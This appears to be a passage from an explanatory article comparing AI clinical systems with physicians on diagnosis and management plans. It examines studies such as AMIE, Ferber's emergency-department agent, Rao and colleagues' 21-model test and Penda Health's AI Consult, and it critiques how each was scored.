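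The physicians' 72% is about twice the median score of physicians with conventional resources on the Grey Matters cases. The groups, tasks and scoring all differ. A specialist can call a sensible plan appropriate even if it omits half of what another specialist might have listed. When raters judge the plan as a whole, primary care physicians look reasonably competent but still do worse than the AI.

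AMIE had some advantages over the physicians. The researchers designed the scenarios around decisions covered by British guidelines from NICE and BMJ Best Practice, so a system that can read long guidelines while it plans should do better on them than on open-ended problems like the Grey Matters cases. The physicians also had to consult by text chat, which most of them don't normally do. Neither side had the patient's earlier records.

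The researchers also wrote a multiple-choice test of medication knowledge from national drug formularies, the official references on doses, interactions and side effects. AMIE did better than physicians on the difficult questions. The test is useful because a well-written plan with a prescribing error can quickly hurt a patient. The Grey Matters rubric for atrial fibrillation gives little weight to the choice of drug.

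### Finding the information in a hospital record

Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues published *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* in *Nature* on the same day as the AMIE study. Their system, which used GPT-4o and o1-preview, worked in a simulated emergency department with an electronic record rather than from a prepared vignette. It had to look up information, question a simulated patient and decide what to order.

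The simulation drew on 574 real cases from MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital records, covering eight diagnoses. Ten physicians did 311 of the same cases. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* gives the results of this comparison:

| | Physicians | AI system | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 78.1% | 87.8% | 9.7 |
| Relevant procedures requested | 38.3% | 53.5% | 15.2 |

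The system requested only slightly more than half of the relevant procedures, so o1-preview's 89% on prepared cases is a poor guide to how complete its orders would be in a setting like this. The figure may be lower because the system had to find the information, because of differences in what counted as relevant, or because of GPT-4o's part in the system. The published totals don't separate these possible causes.

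The physicians' 38.3% is close to the 34% that physicians scored on the Grey Matters cases. Both figures are shares of a list, and in both studies the physicians apparently left out most of the items. Those in Ferber's study still reached the right diagnosis 78% of the time, so physicians can evidently omit many of the procedures on a reference list and diagnose well, though a missed procedure could have mattered for treatment.

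The study also covered only eight diagnoses. The researchers generated the patient's side of the conversation from discharge summaries, which doctors write after they know how the case turned out. A real patient in an emergency department is likely to be less organized and may not mention the most important symptom first.

### Which steps language models get wrong

The results so far mostly favor AI, but Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) reached a more critical conclusion in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*. They tested 21 models, with no physicians taking part, on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference. The questions covered possible diagnoses, tests, final diagnosis and management, in that order, and a fifth group covered other reasoning.

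Every model was weakest at the differential, or list of possible diagnoses. Models often failed to give a completely correct answer to more than 80% of these questions. They failed least on the final diagnosis, and management fell in between. In the researchers' statistical analysis, compared with questions about tests, accuracy was 5 percentage points higher on management, 13 points higher on the final diagnosis, and 8 points lower on the differential. According to Peter Attia MD, a health website, accuracy on final diagnosis and management was about 85 to 95%.

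Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on one answer too early and aren't ready to advise patients without supervision. Their finding is consistent with models planning well once the diagnosis is clear, but less well before then. That matters for management because doctors often must choose tests or treatment before they know what is wrong.

The 80% failure rate makes the models' weakness at differential diagnosis look much larger than it is. The questions ask for every answer that applies, and a model fails if it misses one or adds a wrong one. If a question has 16 options and a model judges each correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would get the whole question right only about 19% of the time (0.9¹⁶) and fail 81% of the time. A final diagnosis usually has one right answer, which gives a model far fewer chances to make a mistake. The weakness is still real,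 because the differential remained the weakest step when the researchers gave partial credit.

These rules are almost the reverse of the Grey Matters scoring, because a single wrong item can make a long answer fail completely.

The researchers also combined the five steps into a single score called PrIME-LLM. They plotted each model's accuracy on a five-sided chart and measured the area inside the line. If $r_1$ to $r_5$ are the accuracies in order around the chart, this works out as

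$$\text{PrIME-LLM} = \frac{r_1r_2 + r_2r_3 + r_3r_4 + r_4r_5 + r_5r_1}{5}$$

The score spreads the models out mainly by squaring their results. A model with 80% accuracy on every step would score 0.64, and one with 88% would score 0.77, which is why the models' scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.78 while their ordinary accuracy ranged from 81 to 90%. The score also ranks the models in nearly the same order as ordinary accuracy does, so it is weak evidence of problems that an average would miss.

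Grok 4 scored highest, in a leading group that also included GPT-5, GPT-4.5, Claude 4.5 Opus and two Gemini 3.0 models. The article's abstract ranks Gemini 1.5 Flash last, but its results section ranks Claude 3.5 Haiku last. Models built for reasoning averaged 0.76 and the others 0.67, a much smaller gap than o1-preview's lead over GPT-4 but in the same direction.

The test probably understated what the newer models could do, because the researchers turned off web search and any optional reasoning settings. Reasoning could help with a differential by giving the model time to review its list, and search could help it find conditions it had missed.

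AMIE gives some idea of how much the setup matters. The version in the *Nature* study ran on a specially trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of the weakest models in Rao and colleagues' comparison. With that training, access to guidelines and a separate planning component, it managed simulated patients at least as well as primary care physicians. A model that does poorly on its default settings can therefore still give good advice as part of a system built around it, so a good result from such a system is little evidence of how the ordinary chatbot would perform.

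### From simulations to clinics

Google has also tried AMIE with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), patients at a primary care clinic talked to it by text before an urgent care appointment. Nobody had to stop a conversation for safety reasons, and patients viewed AI more favorably after using AMIE.

AMIE also wrote management plans, which the researchers didn't show to patients or clinicians but later assessed against patients' charts. This is a sensible way to begin, because a bad plan could not hurt anyone. But it means the study can't show whether AMIE's management advice would improve care, and the absence of safety stops is evidence only about the safety of the conversations.

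Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, gives its clinicians AI advice during patient visits. Korom and colleagues describe its system, AI Consult, in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). Penda first used fixed decision trees that gave reminders for common conditions, but these didn't cover the variety of problems its clinicians saw. An early version based on a language model brought some improvements in care. Penda then had to redesign how it fit into a visit, so that advice came at the right moment and clinicians didn't start ignoring the alerts.

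A written test doesn't account for clinicians ignoring alerts. On the Grey Matters cases, the tenth useful suggestion can score as much as the first, but in a busy clinic it could make the clinician less likely to read any of them. The physicians in the NOHARM study left out good suggestions even without patients waiting, so the problem is probably larger in practice.

Park reports that Microsoft has begun a clinical study of MAI-DxO with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess, in the emergency department and elsewhere in the hospital. The study will be harder than the 304 published cases because there will be no Gatekeeper to supply results for tests that were never performed.

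### How the gaps compare with 89 to 34

The physician comparisons in the table measure different things, so the sizes of their gaps are only roughly comparable.

| Test | What the score measures | Physicians | AI | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey Matters cases | Share of rubric points (median) | 34% | 89% | 55 |
| MAI-DxO, NEJM cases | Correct diagnosis, physicians with references | 36% | 83% | 47 |
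| MAI-DxO, emergency data | Correct diagnosis | 47% | 80% | 33 |
| AMIE, simulated visits | Appropriate plan at first visit | 72% | 95% | 23 |
| Simulated emergency records | Relevant procedures requested | 38.3% | 53.5% | 15.2 |

AI did better in every row, with four different AI setups and several groups of physicians. In NOHARM, many models alone also outscored assisted physicians, even with penalties for inappropriate advice. It would be hard to explain all of these results by flaws in the five Grey Matters cases or their rubrics. Ferber's study and the *Science* paper both show that the AI's lead can be larger for choosing what to do than for naming the disease.

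The newer tests differ from the *Science* result mostly in the size of the AI's lead. The gap was 23 points for AMIE's first-visit plans and 15 points for orders in simulated emergency records, the two comparisons closest to ordinary management. The only gap near 50 points was for rare diseases that generalists seldom diagnose alone. These results suggest that a current model would write a better plan than a generalist working alone, but that its lead would probably be far smaller than the 55 points in the *Science* comparison (89 to 34) if a specialist judged the two plans as a whole.
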